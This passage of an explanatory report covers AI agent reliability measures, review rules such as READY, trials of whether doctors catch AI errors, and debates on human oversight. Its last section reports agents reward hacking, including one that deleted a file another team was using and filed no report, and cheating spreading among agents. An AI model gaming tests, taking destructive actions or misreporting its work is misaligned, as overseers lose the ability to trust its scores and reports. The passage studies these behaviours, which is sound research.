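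Even the corrected score tends to be somewhat too high with only five runs. An agent with a true 80% chance of success on a task will sometimes succeed five times in a row by luck, and its score would average about 0.49 over many such tests instead of the true 0.36. This matters little when comparing agents that have all had five runs. But someone deciding whether to stop checking an agent wants to know how it will behave next month, and should run each task more than five times.

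Agents also tended to vary the order of their actions from one run to the next, though they usually chose the same kinds of action. For an airline, the order can matter a great deal. An agent that opens a customer's account and then checks the caller's identity takes the same steps as one that checks first, but it opens the account before it knows who is calling.

### What has improved

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* combines the results from both benchmarks. All the measures except accuracy and rule-keeping run from 0 to 1, where 1 is best.

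| Measure | Lowest of the 15 agents | Highest of the 15 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 80.0% |
| Consistency of outcomes | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| Accuracy kept when tools fail | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Accuracy kept when instructions are reworded | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Calibration | 0.36 | 0.93 |
| Discrimination | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Tasks with no rule broken | 67% | 99% |

Recent models break far fewer rules, and their average confidence is much closer to their average success rate. Twelve of the 15 agents kept at least 95% of their accuracy when tools failed, but only two did so when the researchers reworded the instructions. Customers phrase the same request in different ways, so an airline should worry more about rewording than about tool failures.

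Consistency has improved less. Smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model can attempt a task in more ways and doesn't always use the same one.

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. The newest models they tested (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash) were all noticeably more accurate than earlier models, but on GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. The tracker has no results yet for the stronger models released since then, so it can't show whether their reliability has caught up with their accuracy.

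Whether the improvement is small depends partly on the scale. The overall reliability score averages consistency, predictability and robustness, and the least accurate agent gets 0.69 while failing at five tasks out of six, which leaves little room for higher scores. The best agent scores 0.87, so it falls 0.13 short of a perfect score, compared with 0.31 for the worst. A reader could fairly call that a large improvement. The separate measures are a better guide than the overall score, which also weights them equally. A reviewer on PREreview, a site for public comments on preprints, objected to the equal weights because a bank would care far more about broken rules than about varying computing costs.

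The researchers left safety out of the total because averages hide rare disasters. To score safety, they multiplied the share of tasks with a violation by the average severity of the violations, on a scale from 0.25 for low to 1 for high, and subtracted the result from 1. An agent that does something disastrous in one task out of 100 would still score 0.99. The most common violation on the airline tasks was a wrong charge or refund.

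The PREreview critic also pointed out that nobody had established how reliable the AI judge was at identifying these violations. This matters more as agents improve, because real violations become rarer and false alarms can outnumber them, as can also happen with AI graders of legal answers.

### Whether enough accuracy would be sufficient

Rabanser and colleagues accept that these measures would stop mattering if agents were accurate enough, but only near perfection. An agent that never fails is perfectly consistent, and full confidence in each of its answers is justified. The agents they tested were far from that level.

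In their essay, Rabanser and colleagues estimate that an agent doing high-stakes work without supervision needs an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999% before the pattern of its failures stops mattering. An agent that handled 10,000 requests a day would make ten mistakes a day at the lower figure and one every ten days at the higher. This accuracy range is the researchers' judgement, not a result of their tests, and the right threshold surely depends on the job. An airline, for example, can reverse a wrong seat assignment much more easily than a cancelled ticket on a full flight.

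They doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach such figures. They expect each tenfold cut in failures to be as hard as the one before, although agents would reach 100% reliability in about three years if the recent trend continued in a straight line. Their forecast is the least certain part of their argument, because it rests on a short series of models that newer ones have already overtaken.

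Their tests could not have confirmed accuracy that high. By the 3/n rule, confirming even 99.9% accuracy takes about 3,000 independent tasks without a failure. An agent that completed all 26 airline tasks could still have a true failure rate of about 11%. Running each task five times shows how much the agent's results vary, but it adds no new kinds of customer or request.

The results do not give a failure rate for any real use either, as Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge. In traditional engineering, reliability is the probability that a system will work without failure for a given time under given conditions. To calculate it, engineers need to know what counts as a failure, what demands the system will face and under what conditions. The researchers argue that nobody can yet specify these for agents in general, since an agent may meet any web page, tool or instruction, and they offer their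 measures as a working substitute. Their argument supports the view that meaningful tests need a defined use, as does their finding that the same agent can score quite differently on the two benchmarks.

### How discrimination determines the amount of review

An agent that isn't accurate enough to do a whole job alone may still do part of it alone, if people can tell which of its answers to check. The simplest way is to have the agent rate its confidence in each answer and review those rated below some threshold. This works only if the wrong answers tend to fall below it.

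Suppose that two agents each answer ten questions and get seven right. The table lists each agent's answers in order of its own confidence.

| Confidence, lowest first | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | wrong | wrong | wrong | right | right | right | right | right | right | right |
| Agent B | right | wrong | right | right | wrong | right | right | right | wrong | right |

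A clinic wants at least nine out of ten answers to be right, and its reviewers correct every mistake they see. If they start with the least confident answers, they need to review two of agent A's answers, but five of agent B's, to find two mistakes. To get all ten right, they would have to review three of A's answers and nine of B's.

Discrimination is usually measured by pairing every right answer with every wrong one and taking the share of pairs in which the right answer has the higher confidence. Each agent has 7 × 3 = 21 such pairs. Agent A ranks all 21 correctly and scores 1. Agent B ranks 11 correctly and scores 0.52, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

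A clinic needs more than good calibration to choose which of an agent's answers to review. An agent that reported 70% confidence in every answer and was right 70% of the time would be perfectly calibrated. But since every answer would have the same confidence, the clinic would have to review all the answers or none.

The agents that the Princeton team tested were weak on discrimination. The most accurate of the 15, which completed 80% of its tasks, scored 0.54, tied for the lowest. On the airline tasks, most agents' confidence did not help identify failures, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 did modestly better than chance. An airline that let one of the other agents act alone whenever its confidence was high would have let through about as many mistakes as if it had chosen the cases at random.

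These scores depend on agents' ratings of their own work, which the PREreview critic considered a poor source. More elaborate methods exist, such as inspecting the probabilities the model gives each word, but companies that rent a model through its standard interface usually can't see these probabilities. The test therefore evaluated a method that most customers could use.

### Choosing a review rule and testing it on new cases

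*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) turns this reasoning into a test that an organisation could use to decide how much to review. The test, READY (Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment), measures the reliability of the agent and its human reviewers together, in three phases.

1. The agent does the job on a sample of real cases. Evaluators grade each result against a definition of success written for that job, and record the agent's confidence.
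2. Using some of the cases, the evaluators look for the cheapest review rule that meets a reliability target. If every review costs the same, this is the rule that sends the fewest cases to people.
3. They freeze the rule and apply it to cases that played no part in choosing it. The rule passes only if the lower 95% confidence limit, the lowest reliability still compatible with the results at that level of confidence, reaches the target.

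The third phase checks whether a rule did well only by luck, since a threshold chosen because it worked well on one set of cases will usually do a little worse on the next. Chatrath and colleagues therefore also required each rule to beat the target by five percentage points in the second phase. Across all the targets they tried, 95% of the rules chosen with this margin passed the final test, compared with 46% of those chosen without it.

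Scale AI, where most of the researchers work, sells evaluation services and so has an interest in persuading companies that they need tests like this one. But the paper reports results that don't support its argument, including one that conflicts with its main comparison.

The case study concerns the retrospective audit of hospital records. An agent might have to decide whether a patient in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It has to find the time of the scan, work out the patient's normal level of creatinine (a waste product that the kidneys remove), check later blood tests and apply a clinical standard. It can answer yes, no, not enough data, or medically ambiguous. An agent that answered yes every time would be right in 47% of cases.

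Sixteen AI systems each audited the same 750 cases, half of them for choosing the rule and half for the final test. Without human review, the systems got 66% to 76% of the first half right. The target accuracy was 76%, and Chatrath and colleagues assumed that a human reviewer would correctly judge 90% of the cases they received.

The main comparison is between GPT-5.4, which was right in 72.8% of cases, and Claude Sonnet 5, which was right in 72.5%. Ranked by accuracy, the two would be about equal, but to qualify at the 76% target, GPT-5.4 had to send 39.2% of cases to a person and Claude Sonnet 5 only 29.6%. The difference comes from discrimination, which was 0.60 for GPT-5.4 and 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 5.

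The reliability of the whole arrangement is

(share accepted × share of those right) + (share reviewed × reviewers' success rate)

For Claude Sonnet 5 in the final test, this was

0.704 × 0.837 + 0.296 × 0.90 = 0.856

About 84% of the answers that skipped review were right. For GPT-5.4, only 78% were right, even though people had taken over more of its doubtful cases. The table scales the results to 1,000 audits. The first two rows use accuracy on the first half of the cases, and the next two use the final test.

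| For 1,000 audits | Cases reviewed by a person | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 alone | 0 | 272 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 alone | 0 | 275 |
| GPT-5.4 with its review rule | 392 | 172 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 with its review rule | 296 | 144 |
| A person reviews every case | 1,000 | 100 |

With Claude Sonnet 5, a hospital would save about 700 reviews and accept 44 more wrong verdicts than if people reviewed everything. That might be acceptable for an audit that looks for general patterns in care, but it would not be if each verdict decided whether a particular patient got a follow-up appointment. The 76% target would have allowed up to 240 wrong verdicts, so a model could pass this test and still be far below the 99.9% that the Princeton team has in mind for high-stakes work.

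### Where the rule breaks down

An agent with better discrimination can still need more review. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen's confidence was the better guide to its mistakes, but Qwen needed review in 61.9% of cases and MiniMax in 33.9%. When an agent uses only a few confidence levels, evaluators have only a few thresholds to choose from. The nearest threshold that met the requirement for Qwen was far stricter than necessary and produced a reliability of 87%. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five levels, and none of its possible thresholds met the requirement, so it qualified only by sending every case to a person.

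GLM-5.2's rule sent only 10.9% of cases to review and reached a measured reliability of 76.2%, just above the target. It failed because the lower confidence limit was 72.5%. An organisation that looked only at measured reliability would have chosen it as the cheapest of the 16 systems.

The results also depend on what counts as success. An agent can reach the right verdict through a faulty process, such as skipping a step the audit requires. About 22% of all runs had a defect serious enough to disqualify them under a stricter definition. When Chatrath and colleagues counted those runs as failures, the average share of cases needing review, across all systems and targets, rose from 53% to 70%. At the 76% target, two of the Gemini systems went from needing review in about 38% of cases to needing it in all of them.

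Scale AI's method works most easily for jobs like auditing, in which the agent finishes its work before anyone has to act on it. Evaluators can save each agent's answers once and test any number of thresholds on them. This doesn't work for a customer service agent that issues refunds as it goes, because a review at the end comes too late. A person would have to step in during the conversation, which changes what the customer and the agent do next. Evaluators would therefore have to run the agent again under every rule they wanted to compare. Chatrath and colleagues describe how to do this but have not yet tried it on a large scale.

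An agent that works this way also needs to ask for help at the right times. Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* tests this by giving agents tasks with missing or conflicting information that they cannot resolve without help. In most benchmarks, an agent that silently guesses can score as well as one that would have asked.

### The assumed success of the reviewers

Nobody reviewed any cases in the READY study. The 90% success rate is an assumption, and much depends on it.

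Chatrath and colleagues repeated their calculations with a rate of 80%. The average share of cases sent to review, across all 16 systems and 31 reliability targets, rose from 53% to 76%. No rule that left any cases to an agent could meet a target above 77.5%. At the 76% reliability target, the share sent to review rose from 29.6% to 41.6% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 39.2% to 68.8% for GPT-5.4.

A less accurate reviewer improves accuracy less per case, so more cases have to go to review to achieve the same gain. Past a certain point, sending more cases to review does harm. Claude Sonnet 5 was right in 84% of the cases where its confidence was highest, so sending those cases to people who are right 80% of the time would create more mistakes than it removed.

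Because reviewers were assumed to be 90% reliable, no rule in the study could push reliability above 90%. At a target of 85%, every system had to send more than 90% of its cases to people, largely because of the study's set-up rather than the agents' performance. The five-point margin raised the requirement to 90%, the same level the reviewers were assumed to achieve, so almost the only way to meet it was to have them review every case.

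A single success rate for reviewers is probably also too simple. Reviewers see the cases that were doubtful for the agent, and many of these will be hard for people too. Chatrath and colleagues recognise this and recommend measuring how reviewers perform, which other researchers have done in experiments. Until a hospital has its own measurement, the most useful figure in the study may be the lowest reviewer success rate at which each rule would still pass, which is 68% for Claude Sonnet 5's rule and 81% for GPT-5.4's. A hospital unsure of its reviewers would have a much wider margin for error with Claude Sonnet 5's rule.

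### Requalifying after a change

READY does much of what supporters of use-by-use certification ask for. It evaluates general-purpose models on one defined job, against a target set in advance, and produces a result that applies only to that job. Like Pan and colleagues, Chatrath and colleagues tie each result to an exact configuration. The hospital can recalculate from the saved answers if it changes only its target or its estimate of the reviewers, but it has to run the agent again if the supplier changes the model.

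Repeating the certification takes little work once the hospital has a set of cases with agreed verdicts, which partly answers the objection about frequent updates. But the final test is fair only if its results don't influence the rule. If a new model fails and the hospital adjusts the threshold after seeing why, the next attempt needs fresh cases, and experts have to agree on the right verdict for each one.

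## Experiments on whether human reviewers catch AI errors

How much an organisation loses when it stops checking an AI system's work depends on how many mistakes its reviewers were catching. If they were approving almost everything, it loses very little. The READY study assumed that reviewers would be right in 90% of the cases they received. Other researchers have measured how people perform when the AI they are working with is wrong.

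### People with AI compared with either alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments measured how well people performed alone, how well an AI system performed alone, and how well people performed using the AI. The paper compares these results using Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

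People working with AI did much better than people working alone (g = 0.64), but slightly worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

| Results included | People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone (g) |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Tasks with a fixed set of options | −0.27 |
| Tasks that involve creating something | +0.19, which could be chance |
| AI better than people | −0.54 |
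| People better than AI | +0.46 |

One team in the analysis ran the same experiment on different tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 69%. At identifying birds, the AI alone was also right 73% of the time, but people alone scored 81% and people with the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

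The −0.54 figure is the most relevant to removing a human check, because organisations usually consider doing so when the AI already outperforms the person. In experiments where it did, adding the person made the results worse on average. But these experiments are only a rough guide to ordinary review. Some participants were students or online workers with little at stake, and an average score can give a fatal error the same weight as a trivial one. The results also varied so much that the average predicts little about any particular job.

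Most of the AI in that analysis was older than today's language models. In October 2026 the same team published an update in *AutoAnalysis* that covers 420 papers on generative AI (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). Only 171 of its 1,955 results include how the AI performed on its own. In those, people working with AI did worse, by 0.35, than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each step, so some of the numbers may be wrong. But the pattern matches the earlier analysis, which drew on almost entirely different studies.

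### When a review adds mistakes

Reviewers can make results worse because they sometimes replace a right answer with a wrong one. Let e be the share of AI answers that are wrong, c the share of those that the reviewer corrects, and w the share of right answers that the reviewer spoils. After the review, the error rate is

e(1 − c) + w(1 − e)

The review reduces errors only if ec is larger than w(1 − e).

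Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, give enough detail to work this out. Each of 46 physicians answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin disease, then saw an AI system's answer and its sources, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But the published counts imply that the AI alone was right in 644 of the 736 cases, or 87.5%. The physicians ended up with the right answer in 31 of the 92 cases that the AI got wrong, and with a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 that it got right:

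0.125 × (1 − 0.337) + 0.104 × 0.875 = 0.174

The physicians therefore finished with 128 wrong answers, 36 more than if they had accepted every answer the AI gave. Exam questions may make the AI look better compared with doctors than it would in practice, because a doctor with a real patient can examine the skin and ask about symptoms that the question doesn't mention.

Human review reduces the number of errors only if reviewers correct more than they introduce, which gets harder as AI improves. If a system is wrong 1% of the time and reviewers correct half of its errors, they must spoil fewer than about one right answer in 200. An organisation can reduce this risk by letting reviewers hold a case for more information but not overwrite the answer, so that a needless objection causes a delay rather than an error. The organisation should also count serious errors separately, because a reviewer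 who stops one fatal dose may be worth having even if they introduce several minor errors.

### Trials with planted or known errors

In a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, 20 primary care physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained errors, according to PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. The physicians sent 35% to 45% of the flawed drafts unedited, and 13 to 15 of them did not properly address the errors, epocrates reports. All but one physician sent at least one reply with an error, according to Medical Economics.

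If the figure of 13 to 15 applies to each error, about six physicians edited a typical flawed draft but left the error in it. A hospital that counts edits as evidence of careful review could easily overestimate how many errors its doctors catch.

Training doesn't stop reviewers from missing AI errors. NEJM Clinician describes a randomised trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT, which gave one group error-free suggestions and the other suggestions with serious planted errors. The second group scored significantly lower, even though only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT.

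Errors that a model makes on its own may be harder or easier to spot than planted ones. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports a 2026 randomised experiment by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues that used GPT-4's own mistakes. The researchers asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 patients each from a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI. The others saw a plain diagnosis, a list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

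| Task and type of AI output | AI answers that were wrong | Share of errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Draft replies to patients | 4 of 18 | 25–35% corrected |
| Scans, plain diagnosis | 5 of 20 | 69–75% rejected |
| Scans, step-by-step reasoning | 4 of 20 | 70% rejected |
| Scans, list of five diagnoses | 7 of 20 | 20–37% rejected |
| Skin disease questions, with sources | 92 of 736 | 34% ended with the right answer |

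The radiologists' figures look better partly because rejecting a wrong diagnosis is easier than finding the right one. A radiologist who gave a different wrong diagnosis still counted as having rejected the AI's. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any of the groups of radiologists.

In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised experiment with nonprofit caseworkers, who help people understand the rules of public benefits programmes such as food stamps. On their own, the caseworkers were right 49% of the time, while the accuracy of the chatbot suggestions ranged from 53% to 100%. Even the least accurate chatbot did slightly better than the average caseworker, who was therefore poorly placed to catch its mistakes.

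The best result for reviewers comes from a trial reported in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, in which general cardiologists worked with AMIE, a medical language model. They reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of its answers. They identified most of the hallucinations, and their assessments had fewer errors overall when they used the model. But the 6.5% counts only hallucinations the cardiologists noticed, so it may be too low. The trial also didn't test AMIE alone, so it can't show how much accuracy would fall if the cardiologists stopped checking.

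### Why reviewers miss errors

People often defer to a machine even when they have evidence that it is wrong, a tendency known as automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing what they believed was an AI system's suggestion. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 20% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 80% when it was correct. Experience helped, but even very experienced radiologists fell from 82% to 46%.

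Physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study were less likely to keep their own right answer when at least one source seemed to support the AI's wrong one. They kept it in 8 of 23 such cases, compared with 23 of 25 when no source seemed to support the AI. The researchers did not assign the sources at random, and the physicians themselves judged whether a source fitted, so the questions with apparent support may simply have been harder. Still, the result supports the Stanford team's concern that misread court cases are more dangerous in legal research than invented ones.

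Reviewers are probably more likely to miss an error when errors are rare. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises work by Parasuraman and Manzey, who explained over-reliance on automation in aviation, medicine and the military as a problem of how people divide their attention. Checking a machine that is nearly always right seldom turns up an error, so people attend to other things. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) warns that reviewers may therefore be more likely to miss each remaining error when a model is more accurate.

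The trials provide little direct evidence on how well reviewers catch rare errors, because between an eighth and a half of the AI's answers in them were wrong. Someone who reviews 100 outputs a day from a system that errs once in 1,000 would see one error every two working weeks on average. Their catch rate could be well below the rates in the table.

Reviewers short of time are likely to skip checks that take effort. In a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, participants corrected fewer of an AI system's wrong suggestions when correcting them took extra work. The experiment varied effort, not deadlines, so it is only indirect evidence about time pressure. But thorough review does take time. *For the record*, a review of AI-written medical notes, cites a simulation in which clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each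 draft, which would add up to an hour and a half for a doctor who sees 20 patients a day.

The same review reports that human checking reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Omissions may be much harder to catch because the reader has to notice something that isn't there. A doctor who was in the room might remember an allergy that the note left out, but a colleague who reads only the note has no memory of the visit to check it against.

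People may also lose the skill they need to check the AI. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced an AI aid. Doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. The study was not randomised, so differences in patients or workload may explain some of the fall. If the loss of skill is real, it also weakens plans that rely on returning to full review when something goes wrong. Radiologists who had not read ordinary mammograms for two years might be out of practice when full review resumed.

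### What Amazon's security leadership said

In an interview with The Register on 20 June 2026, Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, argued against relying on people to approve what AI agents do. "Humans are not terribly consistent," he said (Lyons, 2026, *Why Amazon hates 'human-in-the-loop' AI governance*). According to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*, he expects people who must approve one action after another to do a good job at first, then an acceptable one, and soon a poor one. He compared them to nurses who respond to every alarm on their first day but miss a real emergency after weeks of false alarms.

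Brandwine prefers what he calls "accountability end to end". Each agent at Amazon has its own identity, and the logs record whom it acted for. When an agent's script takes a service down, whoever deployed the agent is responsible, even if nobody approved the script. Amazon also blocks some destructive actions outright, sets a maximum level of access for each agent, and narrows that access for each task.

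The interview gives an experienced engineer's judgement but no measurements of how quickly reviewers get worse. Amazon also has a commercial interest in agents that can work without waiting for approval. But *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that the company increased human involvement in March 2026, after four serious incidents hit its retail website in one week. One problem involved inaccurate advice that an AI agent had taken from an old internal wiki. Amazon then required senior engineers to review AI-assisted changes, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*.

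These positions are compatible if the senior engineers see few changes and have time to understand each one. But if every AI-assisted change goes to them, they will face the same stream of approval requests that Brandwine thinks people handle badly.

### Ben Green's argument and the replies

Lawmakers often respond to doubts about an algorithm by requiring a person to oversee it. Ben Green examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that they rely on people to recognise and correct an algorithm's mistakes, which the evidence suggests people mostly cannot do, and that the requirement makes matters worse by creating a false sense of security. An agency can adopt a system it could not justify using without oversight, because a person will supposedly catch the errors. When something goes wrong, a front-line worker gets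 the blame instead of the people who bought or built the system.

Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to show that the use is appropriate and that any human oversight it proposes works in practice. The public could then review and reject the plan.

The trials only partly support Green's claim about reviewers' ability. Reviewers who correct a third of an AI system's errors prevent some harm, as long as they don't change too many right answers to wrong ones. The danger Green describes arises when officials approve the system as though reviewers would catch nearly every error. Measuring the reviewers' catch rate before approval would remove much of that danger, and Green asks for something similar.

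One reply is that trials that count only planted errors miss other reasons to have human reviewers. Reviewers give the public someone who is accountable for a decision, and a person who has lost a benefit can appeal to someone with the power to restore it. Reviewers may also notice a kind of failure that no test included, such as a chatbot that keeps applying last year's income limit after the rules change.

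These are good reasons to keep people involved, but they don't require anyone to review every case. Under Brandwine's approach, the person who deployed an agent answers for what it does. An agency can guarantee a human decision on appeal, and an audit sample can reveal new kinds of failure, though later than full review would. A reviewer who has no time to think may not provide much accountability. The Next Web reports that IBM has criticised keeping humans in the loop as "liability laundering" and called for people to be accountable at every stage of AI development instead.

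In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), legal scholar Johann Laux argues that institutions should plan for human overseers to make mistakes. Laux draws on the way democracies routinely check and limit the people they put in power, and concludes that reviewers also need to be checked. This fits the experimental evidence better than either trusting reviewers or abandoning human review.

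### Review designs that have done better

Warning reviewers about particular cases can help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested 72 AI-trained physicians on six cases with optional ChatGPT advice. The advice for three of the cases contained planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy, plus a score and a red, amber or green light for each case. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9) than physicians without this information. The lights came from three other AI models, so they were partly a second opinion, and they would be much less useful for mistakes that all the models share.

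The form of the AI's answer matters too. In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI, and 7.2 points more often than those who saw a plain diagnosis. But they followed wrong diagnoses about as often as the plain-diagnosis group did. Some of their advantage came from the model, which was right in 80% of cases with step-by-step reasoning and 75% without it. Among cases where the versions of the advice were either all right or all wrong, the reasoning made no significant difference. The clearest practical lesson is to avoid showing radiologists a list of five possible diagnoses, which led them to accept far more of the model's mistakes.

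According to studies cited in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), an AI's explanations reduce over-reliance if checking its answer is easier than solving the problem, but can otherwise increase it. For example, a reviewer can easily check a citation to a short rule that settles the question, but checking a plausible account of why a patient has one rare disease and not another may take as much expertise as writing it.

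The same paper cites evidence that people rely less on wrong advice if they must decide before they see it. Deciding first does not always prevent such reliance, since the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study also answered first. It may also reduce the benefit of the AI's help. A 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), found that doctors did better than with conventional resources whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second, but neither arrangement clearly outperformed the AI alone.

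Having reviewers decide before they see the AI's answer is most useful if the two answers are then combined by a fixed rule. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) notes that gains are well documented when researchers combine independent human and AI judgements statistically, but that less is known about when people gain from reacting to the AI's output. A clinic could have a doctor and an AI system read the same scan separately, and send only their disagreements to a second doctor. It would still pay for the first doctor's reading, and it would miss the mistakes that both made.

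In the 2026 update by Vaccaro and colleagues, people and AI did better together when they handled different parts of a task. This finding was exploratory, and the experiments that divided the work may have differed from the others in other ways.

Reviewers also need information that the AI doesn't have. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in courts, describes a study of 62 judges, some of whom made better decisions than the algorithm advising them. Those judges seemed better at picking out what mattered in the case reports, such as aggravating circumstances. The Utah doctors, who see what the AI has gathered about each patient, have less chance to do this.

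An organisation can measure how often its reviewers catch errors by planting known ones in the AI output they check, then removing any they miss before the output takes effect. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026) describes a classroom platform that similarly puts small, realistic bugs into AI-written code so that students learn to review it. If reviewers caught 24 of 30 planted errors, the measured catch rate would be 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 61% to 92%. The planted errors would have to resemble the system's real ones and be rare enough that reviewers didn't start looking for them.

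## Models that cheat or behave differently when tested

Reviewers who know that someone is planting errors may check more carefully than usual. Some AI models also behave differently when they recognise a test, and some cheat to pass it. A model could bring either behaviour into every job it does. These behaviours threaten use-by-use certification more than agents' ordinary inconsistency does. Repeating a test reveals inconsistency but may not reveal cheating, because a model that cheats may get a good result every time.

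### How often agents cheat

Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent earns a good score without properly doing the job. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the AI security company Gray Swan on 1 December 2026, compares how often 20 models do this in ordinary tasks. Each model's score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan counts an agent as cheating if it tampers with the scorer, reaches its goal in a way that defeats the purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one example, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

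| Model | Cheating rate | Fewest scenarios in which it can have cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 2 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% | 4 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 13 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 16 |

The last column is calculated from the averages. Gemini 3.8 Flash's cheating rate of 62.8% over 25 scenarios is equivalent to cheating in every run of 15.7 scenarios, so it must have cheated at least once in 16 or more. By the same reasoning, it cheated more often than GPT-6.2 Astra in at least 16 of the 25. A few unusual scenarios can't explain a gap that wide, so the tendency to cheat must be at least partly a trait of the model.

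For the better models, the average cheating rates don't show whether the cheating is concentrated in particular scenarios. Claude Opus 5.5's 4.1% could mean that it cheats in about one in 24 runs of every scenario, or that it cheats every time in one scenario and almost never in the rest. If the cheating is concentrated, an organisation could keep the agent away from one kind of job and trust it with others, as supporters of use-by-use certification would expect. If it is spread evenly, the organisation would have to expect some cheating in every job. Gray Swan releases its data for each environment as well as each model, and a buyer should check the environment data before relying on an average.

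The tracker is also imprecise. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, so its exact rank means little. The 25 scenarios are less varied than they might seem because they share 11 environments. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

Whatever the trait is, it varies between model versions from the same maker. The 62.8% and 8.0% rates both come from Google models, and Anthropic's rate fell from 14.1% to 4.1% between Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 5.5. An organisation whose supplier replaces the model could end up with an agent that cheats much less or much more.

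A low cheating rate is also weak evidence that a model lacks other faults. Gray Swan separately tests prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. Eastmoney's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026) reports that Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best, with attackers succeeding 2.3% and 2.5% of the time. But Google's Gemini 4 models had cheating rates between 8.0% and 19.5%, well above those of the best models. A single ranking of models by trustworthiness would hide this difference.

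### How the setting changes the rate

The same model can cheat rarely in one setting and often in another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Agents rarely cheated when they worked alone. When they could read a shared record of their teammates' work, 94% of those that saw a cheat that had been accepted also cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

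Agents repeated the behaviour when Vaid then gave them a new problem and an empty record, which left them no recent example to copy. Of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record.

Both sides can use these results. If an agent's surroundings affect cheating this much, an organisation can learn a lot by testing the agent where it will work, and it can specify those surroundings in the operating domain. But few organisations would think to list "other agents' rejected work" among the conditions of a use. Testing an agent alone would also greatly underestimate how often it cheats in a team.

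### Cheating on the evidence itself

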